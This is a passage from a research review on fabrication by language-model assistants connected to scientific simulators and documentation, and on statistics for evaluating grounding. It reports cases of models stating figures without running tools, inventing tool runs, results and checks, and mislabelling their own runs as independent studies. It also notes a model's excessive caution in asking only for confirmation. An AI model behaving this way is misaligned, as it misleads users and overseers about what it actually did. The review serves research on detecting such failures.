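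Retrieved documents may be out of date or incomplete. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* that documentation for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids, may describe older versions of its input format. They don't measure how often this causes an error.

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) measures the effect of damaged documentation on models that write code. When the researchers deleted the code examples from the documentation of four less-used libraries, performance fell by 58% for a Qwen model and 68% for GPT-4o. On Pandas, which is very popular, the Qwen model's performance fell by 36%, presumably because it had learned more about Pandas in training. Most other kinds of damage had much smaller effects. Simulators are usually closer in popularity to the less-used libraries, so their developers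 may gain more from adding worked examples than from polishing descriptions.

*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) describes a partial remedy for outdated documentation in an assistant that simulates large numbers of separate particles. Its developers checked the documentation against a running copy of the simulator, and the assistant rereads it when the simulator reports an error. This works for a command that no longer exists, but not for one that still runs but now does something else.

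A passage can also be correct but apply to a different case. GEOS has separate material models called DruckerPrager, ExtendedDruckerPrager, DruckerPragerHardening and ViscoDruckerPrager, and a true statement about one may be false for another. The astronomy assistant sometimes made this kind of mistake when a user asked about "this survey" without naming it, by picking a survey and answering for that one. Neither study gives a rate for such errors, and a judge who checks only whether the passage supports the claim would miss them.

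Citations can be wrong even when the claim is right. At the Advanced Photon Source, about 73% of the documents the assistant cited were among those listed as evidence for the reference answer. Some of the rest may be valid, because each reference answer lists only two or three passages and other documents may support the same claim. But some are mistakes, as in one answer with correct figures where the citation pointed to a neighbouring logbook entry from the same series of tests.

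The astronomy assistant's software lets it cite only passages that the search returned. This prevents invented references, but Boscoe and colleagues still found invented details in the answers.

### A limit from a standard and a stress from a solver

Many engineering questions need both documents and a simulator. Suppose the user asks whether the cantilever's peak stress is within the limit in the project's design standard. The standard, invented for this example, allows stress up to 60% of the steel's yield strength. For steel that yields at 250 MPa, the limit is 150 MPa, and the beam's stress of 24 MPa is well below it.

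| The assistant has | Where the 24 MPa comes from | Where the 150 MPa comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The model's own arithmetic | The model's memory |
| Documents | The model's own arithmetic, with a retrieved formula | The standard |
| A simulator | The solver | The model's memory |
| Both | The solver | The standard |

Only an assistant with both can trace each number to a source. Even then, the conclusion can be wrong. Some standards compare the stress under the actual load with a reduced strength, as this one does. Others multiply the load by a safety factor, say 1.5, and compare the resulting stress with the full yield strength. If the load on the beam were 8 kN, it would fail either test:

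| Method | Stress | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual load, reduced strength | 192 MPa | 150 MPa | Fails |
| Load multiplied by 1.5, full strength | 288 MPa | 250 MPa | Fails |
| Actual load, full strength | 192 MPa | 250 MPa | Passes, wrongly |

The last row combines a stress from one method with a limit from the other. The solver supports the 192 MPa and a document supports the 250 MPa, so a judge who checks each number against its source would miss the mistake. To avoid it, the assistant has to read the standard before running the solver, because the standard determines which load to simulate.

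No published study appears to compare all four setups on the same questions: a model alone, with documents, with a simulator, and with both. SimulRAG, for example, treats simulator output as the retrieved source, and Xu and colleagues add only the simulator's handbook. Several studies keep the simulator and vary the documents. In *AutoB2G* (2026), an assistant writes simulations of buildings connected to the power grid. Without retrieval, it left out more necessary functions and added more unnecessary ones, especially on complex tasks.

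Ho and colleagues found that how much retrieval helps depends on the simulator. For LAMMPS, which simulates atoms and molecules, the hard part is choosing correct values and units, and retrieval and a short summary of lessons from earlier runs produced the improvement. For OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow, the assistant more often left out whole files, and the most useful addition was a check that stopped it from finishing until the files were complete.

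*PFAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for power-grid simulation and sets out a comparison of the base model with versions that add extra training, retrieval or both. The retrieval version also has a stricter procedure for writing code, so any improvement over the base model could come from the documents or the procedure.

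## Where do fabrications survive once a simulator is connected?

A language model can still fabricate after a simulator is connected. It can make errors at every step from the request to the answer, and a check that catches errors at one step often misses those at the next.

### The model answers without running the tool

Shamseldein found a clear example while developing Grid-Mind. A user asked how much load a standard test grid could take at bus 14 (a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered about 127 MW without running the capacity tool. The tool gives a limit of 3.9 MW, so the model's figure was about 33 times too high.

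The tool finds the limit by repeatedly halving a range. It runs a full connection study at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the limit, and stops when the range is narrower than 1 MW. A starting range of 0 to 500 MW requires about nine studies, which a language model can't realistically carry out without the tool.

Shamseldein responded with three defences:

| Defence | How it works | What it misses |
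|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt forbids specific figures for parts of the grid unless they come from a tool run in the conversation or a published standard | Any case where the model ignores the prompt |
| Forced routing | A program recognises capacity questions by their wording and runs the capacity tool without waiting for the language model | Questions about anything else, such as voltage, and capacity questions in unexpected wording |
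| Number scan | A program searches the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW", and adds a warning if no analysis tool ran in that turn | Figures in other wording, and invented figures in any turn where an analysis tool did run |

The instructions also cover a fabrication with no false numbers. The model had sometimes cited its own earlier runs from the same conversation as "historical studies", which made them sound like independent evidence.

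The scan's biggest weakness is that it exempts a whole turn at once. In the beam assistant, a single solver run would exempt every figure in the answer, including any the model made up.

Checking each number separately is stricter but easy to do badly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tools' results. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. Without the monitor, the model got 24% of those questions wrong, compared with 56% of all questions. The rule was therefore worse than withholding answers at random, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. The percentages are rough because crude text matching determined which answers counted as wrong. An engineering version would also have to allow for rounding, unit conversions and numbers from the user's question.

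Shamseldein tested the defences by switching off forced routing and the number scan while leaving the instructions in place. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 8 capacity questions. Neither model fabricated a figure with the two defences on or off, so the ablation shows no benefit against fabrication.

The ablation can't rule out a benefit either. A model that fabricated answers to 30% of such questions would still answer eight without a fabrication about 6% of the time. The number scan also counted the fabrications, so it would have missed a made-up figure in wording it didn't recognise. The ablation didn't test the instructions, which stayed on throughout. The clearest gain was in speed, with DeepSeek-R1's average response time falling from 94 to 28 seconds.

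In the eight-request pilot, GPT-4o only asked for confirmation, so it scored 0% for choosing the right tool, while both DeepSeek models scored 62.5%. GPT-4o's score reflects excessive caution and does not measure fabrication.

### The model invents a tool or its result

Some models describe a tool run that could not have happened. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, examined whether training for stronger reasoning makes this more common. They used two tasks with 296 queries each:

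- In the no-tool task, the query names a tool, but the model has no tools at all.
- In the distractor task, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

A model that lacks the tool it needs should say so. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

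Yin and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. One version learned to call tools directly, and another had to write out its reasoning before each call:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, distractor | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
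| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

They link the jump to reasoning because the two training set-ups were otherwise the same. But the reasoning version also improved greatly at ordinary tool tasks, so it may just have become more likely to use tools. That can't fully explain the jump, because training on school mathematics without tools also raised both hallucination rates.

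In all eight pairs of already released models tested, the reasoning version had a higher rate on both tasks, though the increases were often much smaller. The no-tool rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1. For Kimi K2, it rose from 1.0% to 4.4% in the reasoning version, or from about 3 responses to 13.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, applied a strict definition of hallucination, counting any response in which the model claimed that a missing tool existed, used one, tried to write one, or answered the question directly. Yin and colleagues had removed queries that a model could answer from memory, so a direct answer usually had to be invented. The same rule would be unfair on the beam question, because a model without a solver could calculate 3.2 mm from the textbook formula, explain that it had done so, and still count as hallucinating.

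Telling the reasoning version not to use unavailable tools lowered its no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses over fabricated ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing fixes work on the tool configuration they were tuned for but can backfire on others. Developers may therefore need to retest an assistant after renaming a simulator's functions.

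No later study appears to have repeated the missing-tool test, and related studies give mixed results:

- *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models where they lack knowledge, found more hallucination in reasoning models. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise its rate.
- *HalluHard* (2026) covers conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did about as badly as its standard one.
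- In the gridworlds of Liu and colleagues, extended reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on perceptual questions from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised it on causal questions from 19.7% to 24.0%.

The training reward may matter more than the amount of reasoning. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) measured fabrication in one line of chemistry models through training. The original model fabricated 34.7% of the claims in its reasoning. Training on worked examples lowered this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left it at 22.6%. When the reward also depended on whether the claims were grounded, the rate fell to 4.3%.

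Hallucinated tool calls are common in long tasks. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3% of the runs that succeeded. A call to something that doesn't exist normally returns an error, which gives the agent a chance to recover. There is no such error when the model claims in its answer to have run a tool but never called it.

### The simulator solves the wrong problem

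A solver can run correctly on the wrong problem, as it did with the beam lying flat. This error is easiest to prevent when a request lacks a required value. Shamseldein's assistant at first handled only 2 of 15 such requests correctly. After a new rule made it ask for the missing bus, size or type of connection before running anything, it handled all 15 correctly.

The rule made the assistant ask for details it didn't need. Mostly for this reason, the assistant chose the right tool for only 11 of 16 complete requests in the full test. The rule also covers only the values on its list.

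Simulators have many settings that nobody thinks to put on such a list. Lie and colleagues show the consequences with JutulGPT, running on GPT-5.2. The assistant built an oil reservoir model with 300,000 cells, in which four wells inject water to push oil towards three others. It then described the finished model in three ways, and a fresh session rebuilt the model from each description. All three rebuilt models ran successfully and gave plausible results, but each differed from the original:

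| Description | Differences in the rebuilt model |
|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for reproducing the model | Different random rock properties, because the new code drew random numbers in another order from the same seed |
| Technical report | Different rock properties, and fluids that could not be compressed |
| Journal-style summary | Both of those differences, plus different well positions and a different dome shape, which changed the amount of fluid in the reservoir |

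The change in compressibility had a large effect. Oil and water formed a patchy mixture in the original model, but in the one rebuilt from the technical report, the water sank quickly and ran along the bottom layer.

JutulGPT's simulation treated the fluids as compressible because its code used the simulator's default, so the choice appeared in neither the script nor the assistant's log of assumptions. The journal-style summary described the densities as constant, which was false for that run. A judge comparing the summary with the script would have found no line that contradicted it.

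Both versions are consistent with the user's request, which didn't mention compressibility. But an engineer who received only one would have no warning that the water's path depended on this setting.

An equation can also depend on an assumption that goes unchecked. In *Epistemic Closure*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated the heating of wet sandstone. The water in the rock's pores expands as it warms, and if it can't escape, the pressure may crack the rock. One published formula for the pressure assumes the rock is "undrained", meaning that no water escapes. A baseline that applied the formula without checking this condition wrongly predicted that the rock would fail.

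Wu and colleagues' agent first compared two timescales:

$$De = \frac{\text{time the water needs to drain}}{\text{time over which the rock heats up}}$$

This ratio, the Deborah number, was between 0.001 and 0.01, so the water could drain at least 100 times faster than the rock heated up. The agent added drainage to the model, and the simulated rock stayed intact, a result that Wu and colleagues describe as consistent with experiments.

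The original formula was sound for its intended conditions and reproduced a laboratory experiment on undrained heating. The solver also worked, but anyone who reported its output faithfully would have predicted a failure that doesn't happen. The study covers one case, with a baseline the researchers set up themselves, so it can't show how often assistants make this mistake.

*PhysMent* points to the same limit on checking prose against output: its groundedness scores barely tracked accuracy. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* estimates how much harm a single wrong input does, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. After a model had written its first tool call, the experiment replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Each of the 1,085 altered runs had a matching run without the change:

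| Scoring method | Wrong answers without the change | Wrong answers with the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the correct tool results | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| Majority vote of three language models | 67.2% | 69.7% | 2.5 points |

The language models missed most of the effect because they compared each answer with a description of the task rather than the correct tool result. Without that result, a temperature forecast for Manchester looks as plausible as one for London.

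The first row understates the harm for assistants that use their tools properly, since some models rarely made a valid call. In the 376 pairs where the altered call went through and no call failed, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the problem and repeat the call with the right value. Models would probably notice even less often if they had chosen the wrong value themselves.

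### The model misreads or embellishes the output

Once the right simulation has run, the model still has to describe it. *ToolHACE* contains 48,741 examples of answers based on tool output, 11,606 of them for testing. They are either correct or contain one of four types of error. The last column gives each type's share of 2,155 faulty answers that small open models wrote naturally:

| Error type | Meaning | Example for the beam | Share |
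|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the output | The answer gives the tip deflection as 1.0 mm, the value halfway along | 14.2% |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds information that the output doesn't support | The answer gives the steel's yield strength | 29.8% |
| Undergeneration | The answer leaves out output that the user needs | The answer omits the peak stress | 32.7% |
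| Missing tool | The answer claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | The answer offers to email the results to a client | 23.3% |

The invented mesh-convergence check doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. No tool was missing, because the solver could have performed the check, and overgeneration excludes claims about tool actions. An evaluation of simulation assistants would need a separate category for checks that the assistant could have run but only claimed to have run.

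The detectors had to identify the type of error and find the exact words that were wrong. Undergeneration has no wrong words to find, so the scores below leave it out. They are F1 scores out of 100:

| Detector | Type of error, average | Exact words, average | Exact words, answer mismatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 65.0 | 65.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with instructions only | 64.5 | 65.5 | 52.8 |
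| Kimi 2.6, with instructions only | 65.9 | 67.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in document-based answers | 72.0 | 44.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on *ToolHACE* | 95.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

All five detectors were worst at locating contradictions, which include wrong numbers. This is a problem for engineering, where a wrong number may be the most dangerous error. A program can compare numbers more reliably, but only if it can match each number in the prose to the output value it refers to.

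Training on similar examples clearly helps, but the 95.4 is probably optimistic for real use. The developers created many of the errors by editing correct exchanges, for instance by changing a value in the tool's output so it no longer matched the answer, and such edits can leave clues. In an early version, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them from that phrase alone. The developers removed this clue and another based on answer length, but others may remain.

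### Errors that spread through later steps

An early error can affect everything the model does afterwards. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCHEMA, which scores the claims in an agent's intermediate reasoning as well as its final answer. The agents answered biomedical questions by searching the web and scientific literature, so this is evidence about reasoning with tools in general, not about simulators.

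A language model extracts the factual claims from the agent's reasoning, and a judge compares them with evidence. Each claim gets a penalty $\rho$ of 0 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if the judge can't verify it and 1 if the evidence refutes it. For $n$ claims, the hallucination severity is the average penalty:

$$HS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_j$$

A weighted version gives more importance to claims about central concepts. If a claim's concept has $d$ links in a graph of biomedical knowledge, then

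$$w_j = 1 + \log(1 + d_j) \qquad\qquad HS^w = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\rho_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A concept with 99 links has a weight of about 5.6, and one outside the graph has a weight of 1. Suppose an agent makes one claim about each concept, and one claim is refuted while the other is supported. The agent's unweighted severity is 0.5 whichever claim is refuted. Its weighted severity is 0.85 if the refuted claim is about the well-connected concept and 0.15 if it is about the other.

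Feng and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is presumably the share of claims that the evidence refutes. The results for ten models on 800 questions about proteins were:

| Model | Final answers correct | Hallucination rate | Severity | Weighted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 6.8% | 0.297 | 0.326 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.9% | 8.3% | 0.283 | 0.303 |
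| Llama 4 Scout | 60.0% | 8.5% | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.179 | 0.268 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% | 6.8% | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.4% | 7.8% | 0.187 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 54.6% | 5.6% | 0.242 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 13.2% | 0.270 | 0.290 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 42.8% | 6.1% | 0.206 | 0.262 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.9% | 5.0% | 0.275 | 0.309 |

Accuracy is a poor predictor of the measures in the other columns. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest hallucination rate but also the fewest correct answers. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were almost equally accurate, but DeepSeek's severity was about twice as high. Across the ten models, the correlation between accuracy and weighted severity is about 0.2 on these questions and 0.5 on another 495 pathology questions. If anything, the more accurate models had more severe errors, but ten models are too few to establish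 that.

However, a high severity score doesn't necessarily mean that a model made many false claims. If the hallucination rate is the share of refuted claims, then more than half of every model's severity score in the table comes from claims the judge couldn't verify. A model that discusses obscure but true facts could therefore score badly.

Feng and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Their figures may not support this, because by default their software calculates severity only for runs that ended in a wrong answer. If they used that setting for the published results, the severity scores cover only failed runs and can't show how often runs with correct answers contain false steps.

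A separate experiment gives more direct evidence that errors spread. Intern-S1-Pro answered 141 of 346 protein questions incorrectly. For each wrong answer, other agents replaced false claims in the model's reasoning with corrections, left the earlier reasoning unchanged and let the model continue from there. The final answer became correct in 65 cases, or 46%. Corrections worked less often when the model had stated a false fact (13 of 36) than when it had the right evidence but connected it to the wrong answer (33 of 68). The procedure could try several corrections, so some successes may have been luck.

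The same approach would work well with a simulator. If the beam assistant had swapped width and depth, correcting that one mistake and rerunning the solver would fix all the false claims that followed from it.

### Which measurement catches which failure?

Most of these failures are invisible to at least one common score:

| Failure | Measurement that would catch it | Measurement that could miss it |
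|---|---|---|
| The model states a figure without running the tool | Trace each figure to a tool result in the log | A judge who sees only the prose |
| The model invents a tool, a run or a check | Compare every action the answer describes with the log, and include questions whose tool is missing | A faithfulness score that penalises only contradictions |
| The model never delivers a result, because it keeps asking questions or runs out of steps, as Gemini 3 Flash often did on PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | Share of answerable requests that end in a usable answer | Hallucination-free rate |
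| The input contains a wrong or assumed value | Compare the input that actually ran with the request | Faithfulness to the output |
| The simulator applies a default that nobody chose | List every active setting, including defaults, and vary those the request leaves open | A log of the assistant's stated assumptions |
| The equations do not suit the case | Expert review, a test of whether the equations' conditions hold, or a measurement | Convergence and conservation checks |
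| The model misreads the output | Compare each claim with the output value it refers to | A check that the number appears somewhere in the output |
| The model adds unsupported claims | Faithfulness score that requires support for every claim | Accuracy of the final number |
| The model leaves out a result the user needs | Completeness score | Factuality and faithfulness scores |
| An early error spreads to later steps | Score the intermediate claims, then correct the suspected error and rerun | Accuracy of the final answer |

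## What test would isolate the effect of grounding?

To isolate the effect of grounding, researchers have to ask one model the same questions with and without each source, use the same judge throughout, and change nothing else. With simulators and documents as the sources, that makes four conditions. A fifth serves as a control:

| Condition | Simulator | Documents | Instructions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
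| Plain model | No | No | The question alone, one answer |
| Documents | No | Yes | The assistant's |
| Simulator | Yes | No | The assistant's |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The assistant's |
| Control | No | No | The assistant's |

The control is needed because connecting a simulator changes several things at once. The model also gets longer instructions, perhaps including a rule against unsupported figures, and many more steps to reconsider its answer. Any of these might reduce fabricated claims even without a simulator. Comparing the simulator condition with the control measures the effect of the simulator, and comparing the control with the plain model measures the effect of the instructions and extra steps.

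The control's instructions should state that no simulator is available. Otherwise the model may invent a simulator run, as Yin and colleagues' models did when their tools were missing.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, used a similar series of conditions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini school arithmetic problems, most of them with distracting text added, and introduced one part of the tool-calling procedure at a time:

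| Condition | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without tools | 90.7% | |
| The same, with a prompt in the tool-calling format | 86.8% | −4.0 points |
| Tool calls to a dummy calculator | 48.8% | −37.9 points |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 points |

A researcher who compared only the last two rows would conclude that the calculator added 28 points, although the model scored 14 points lower with it than with no tools. Of the 780 problems the model solved with the working calculator but missed with the dummy, it also solved 744 by reasoning alone.

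The dummy calculator is a poor control, though, because getting nothing useful back from a calculator can itself lead the model to a wrong answer. The 38-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the tool-calling procedure alone lowers the model's score. The same model lost only 0.6 points overall on questions that mainly required looking up facts.

The test needs all four combinations of documents and simulator access (neither, each alone, and both) because the effect of one may depend on the other. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) had models choose numerical settings for physics simulators, such as how finely to divide space. Worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate of first guesses by 17–29%. But when the models could run the simulator and adjust, the same examples made them do worse, because the models stayed too close to the settings in the examples.

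Suppose that in the control, 20% of answers contain a fabricated claim, compared with 12% with documents, 10% with a simulator and 8% with both. The simulator lowers the rate by 10 percentage points by itself, but by only 4 if the assistant already has the documents. A developer whose assistant already searches documents would need to know the second figure.

The judge should be blind to which condition produced an answer, but it needs the log to detect invented runs. It can score the factual claims in the prose first, then open the log. Experts also have to label a sample from every condition, since the judge's error rates may differ across conditions.

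### What changes when the model changes

Many studies compare a new tool-using system with a different or older model, which mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the model. On PHREEQC-MCQ-200, adding the simulator raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 15 points. Replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4 while keeping the simulator raised accuracy by a further 18.5 points. A study that compared only GPT-5.4 with the simulator to GPT-5.1 without it could not separate the two gains.

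The software around the model matters too. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, half of its 20 failures came from running out of time or turns, so different limits might have changed the result.

Companies update their models, so the same name may not always refer to the same version. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for evaluating research assistants, recommends tracking model versions and using them consistently. Running all five conditions in the same few days, in mixed order, would also prevent an update from affecting only one of them.

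### What zero errors can establish

Shamseldein found no fabricated figures in eight capacity questions, with or without the extra defences. If a model fabricates in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

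For eight answers, that is 31%. To claim a rate below 1%, a researcher needs 299 clean answers:

| Clean answers, with no fabrications | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A common shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the limit at $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples above 30. For eight answers, the rule gives 37.5%, which is too high. If the researcher finds one fabrication, they need 473 answers instead of 299 to support the same claim.

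The same guide also covers how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, which matters just as much here because the calculation assumes that the judge catches every fabrication. If the judge catches 80% of them and raises no false alarms, the number of clean answers needed rises from 299 to 373. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a general version of this adjustment, which first estimates the judge's error rates and then tests whether the true failure rate is below a chosen limit.

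Shamseldein's study contains 32 clean runs, from two models with and without the defences. Treating them as 32 independent tests would lower the limit to 9%, but they repeat the same eight questions.

### An interval for any rate

Most error bars use the formula $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. If none of eight answers contains a fabrication, the formula gives 0% plus or minus 0%, even though eight answers are too few to show that the model never fabricates. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

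They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The extra terms pull the interval towards 50% and keep it from shrinking to nothing. Without the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 of the 200 geochemistry questions right, or 42.0%, and Zhang and colleagues report a Wilson interval of 35.4% to 48.9%. The usual formula gives 35.2% to 48.8%, so the choice hardly matters there. For zero fabrications in eight answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%.

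Neither formula works for an F1 score, because F1 is not a simple average over questions. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method for F1.

### Only changed answers reveal a difference

When the same model answers the same questions with and without a simulator, many results don't change. GPT-5.1 answered 46 questions correctly in both conditions and missed 60 in both. Only the other 94 questions provide evidence about which condition is better. The model got 62 of them right only with the simulator and 32 only without it.

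If the simulator made no difference on average, each changed question would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{gained} - \text{lost})^2}{\text{gained} + \text{lost}} = \frac{(62-32)^2}{62+32} = 9.57$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance only two or three times in 1,000, so the test supports a real gain. The estimated gain is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24.

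The formula becomes unreliable when few answers change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the mid-*p* version of the test when fewer than 20 answers change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that mid-*p* performs better than the traditional exact test. With mid-*p*, five changes are significant at the usual 5% level if all go the same way.

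Pairing answers by question also removes some noise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. According to a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. GPT-5.1's results with and without the simulator had a correlation of only about 0.08, so pairing barely narrowed the interval. Lucky guesses in the baseline are a likely reason, since they don't depend on how hard a question is to answer with the simulator.

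The same test works for fabrication if the judge records whether each answer contains a fabrication. Suppose 8% of questions produce one only in the control, 3% only with the simulator and 2% in both. The simulator then halves the rate, from 10% to 5%. A study would need about 340 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Comparing every pair of five conditions takes ten tests. If grounding had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to analyse several conditions together and correct for the number of comparisons. Researchers can also reduce the problem by naming a few comparisons in advance, such as the simulator against the control.

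### Why 200 questions are not 200 tests

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But the 200 geochemistry questions come from 21 scenarios, and a model that sets up a scenario wrongly may miss most of the questions in it. In one scenario with ten questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right with the simulator, while GPT-5.2 got two right.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual adjustment, called the design effect. If each group has $m$ questions and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent questions that the test is worth is

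$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(m-1)} = \frac{200}{1 + 0.2 \times 8.5} \approx 74$$

Here $m$, the average number of questions per scenario, is about 9.5, and 0.2 is an assumed correlation. An assumption of 0.2 is fairly cautious, since most published correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues allow for the grouping in an appendix to their benchmark paper. They repeatedly draw 21 scenarios at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the average accuracy each time. The table compares their intervals with Wilson intervals that treat every question as independent:

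| Model | Independent questions | Grouped by scenario | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with simulator | 78.3% to 88.4% | 77.8% to 92.6% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with simulator | 65.9% to 78.2% | 64.0% to 82.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with simulator | 47.1% to 60.8% | 41.7% to 60.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without simulator | 35.4% to 48.9% | 36.6% to 52.8% | 1.2 |

A correlation of 0.2 would make the intervals about 1.6 times as wide. The actual ratios suggest that the 200 questions provide as much information as about 85 to 140 independent ones. The comparison is rough because the appendix weights every scenario equally, although one has 19 questions and another has one.

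Grouping can change whether a gain is statistically significant. With a design effect of 2.7, GPT-5.1's McNemar statistic falls from 9.57 to about 3.5, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the interval for its 15-point gain becomes roughly 0 to 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 104 answers and lost 10, so its statistic would still be about 29. GPT-5.1's gain may be more secure than this calculation suggests, because the relevant correlation is between changes in the answers, which the published intervals do not measure.

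Grouping can also have a larger effect than it does on this benchmark. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that it tripled the standard error. Claims in the same answer form a group too, so 20 claims from one answer are not 20 independent tests of an assistant. A new test could avoid much of the problem by asking only one question per scenario.

### Running each question more than once

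A model can answer the same question differently each time. In four runs with the simulator, GPT-5.1's accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 55.5%. The number of questions it answered correctly was spread almost evenly over the possible results:

| Runs with the right answer, of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | 44 | 34 | 40 | 42 |

Miller works through the case where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, averaging two runs per question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few runs per question, new questions are therefore a better use of the budget.

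The baseline also needs repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a useful way to check the analysis by comparing two samples of the same model under the same condition. If the analysis finds an effect there, it has underestimated the noise.

Some researchers instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against this, because it can change the model's average score and even increase the differences between questions.

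### Choosing the questions

Questions that resemble the training data can bias the comparison in either direction. Without the simulator, a model may reproduce a memorized answer, which makes grounding look less useful, but with it, the model may reproduce a memorized working input file, which makes the simulator look easier to use than it is. Zhang and colleagues took topic ideas from PHREEQC's official examples and a user forum, both likely to be in training data. Questions with new values and set-ups would reduce this risk.

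Developers can also tune an assistant's instructions on questions too similar to the test questions. Shamseldein checked for this by comparing 61 distinct user messages in the test with 72 in the tuning set, and found no exact matches. That check would miss a test question that was a slightly reworded tuning question.

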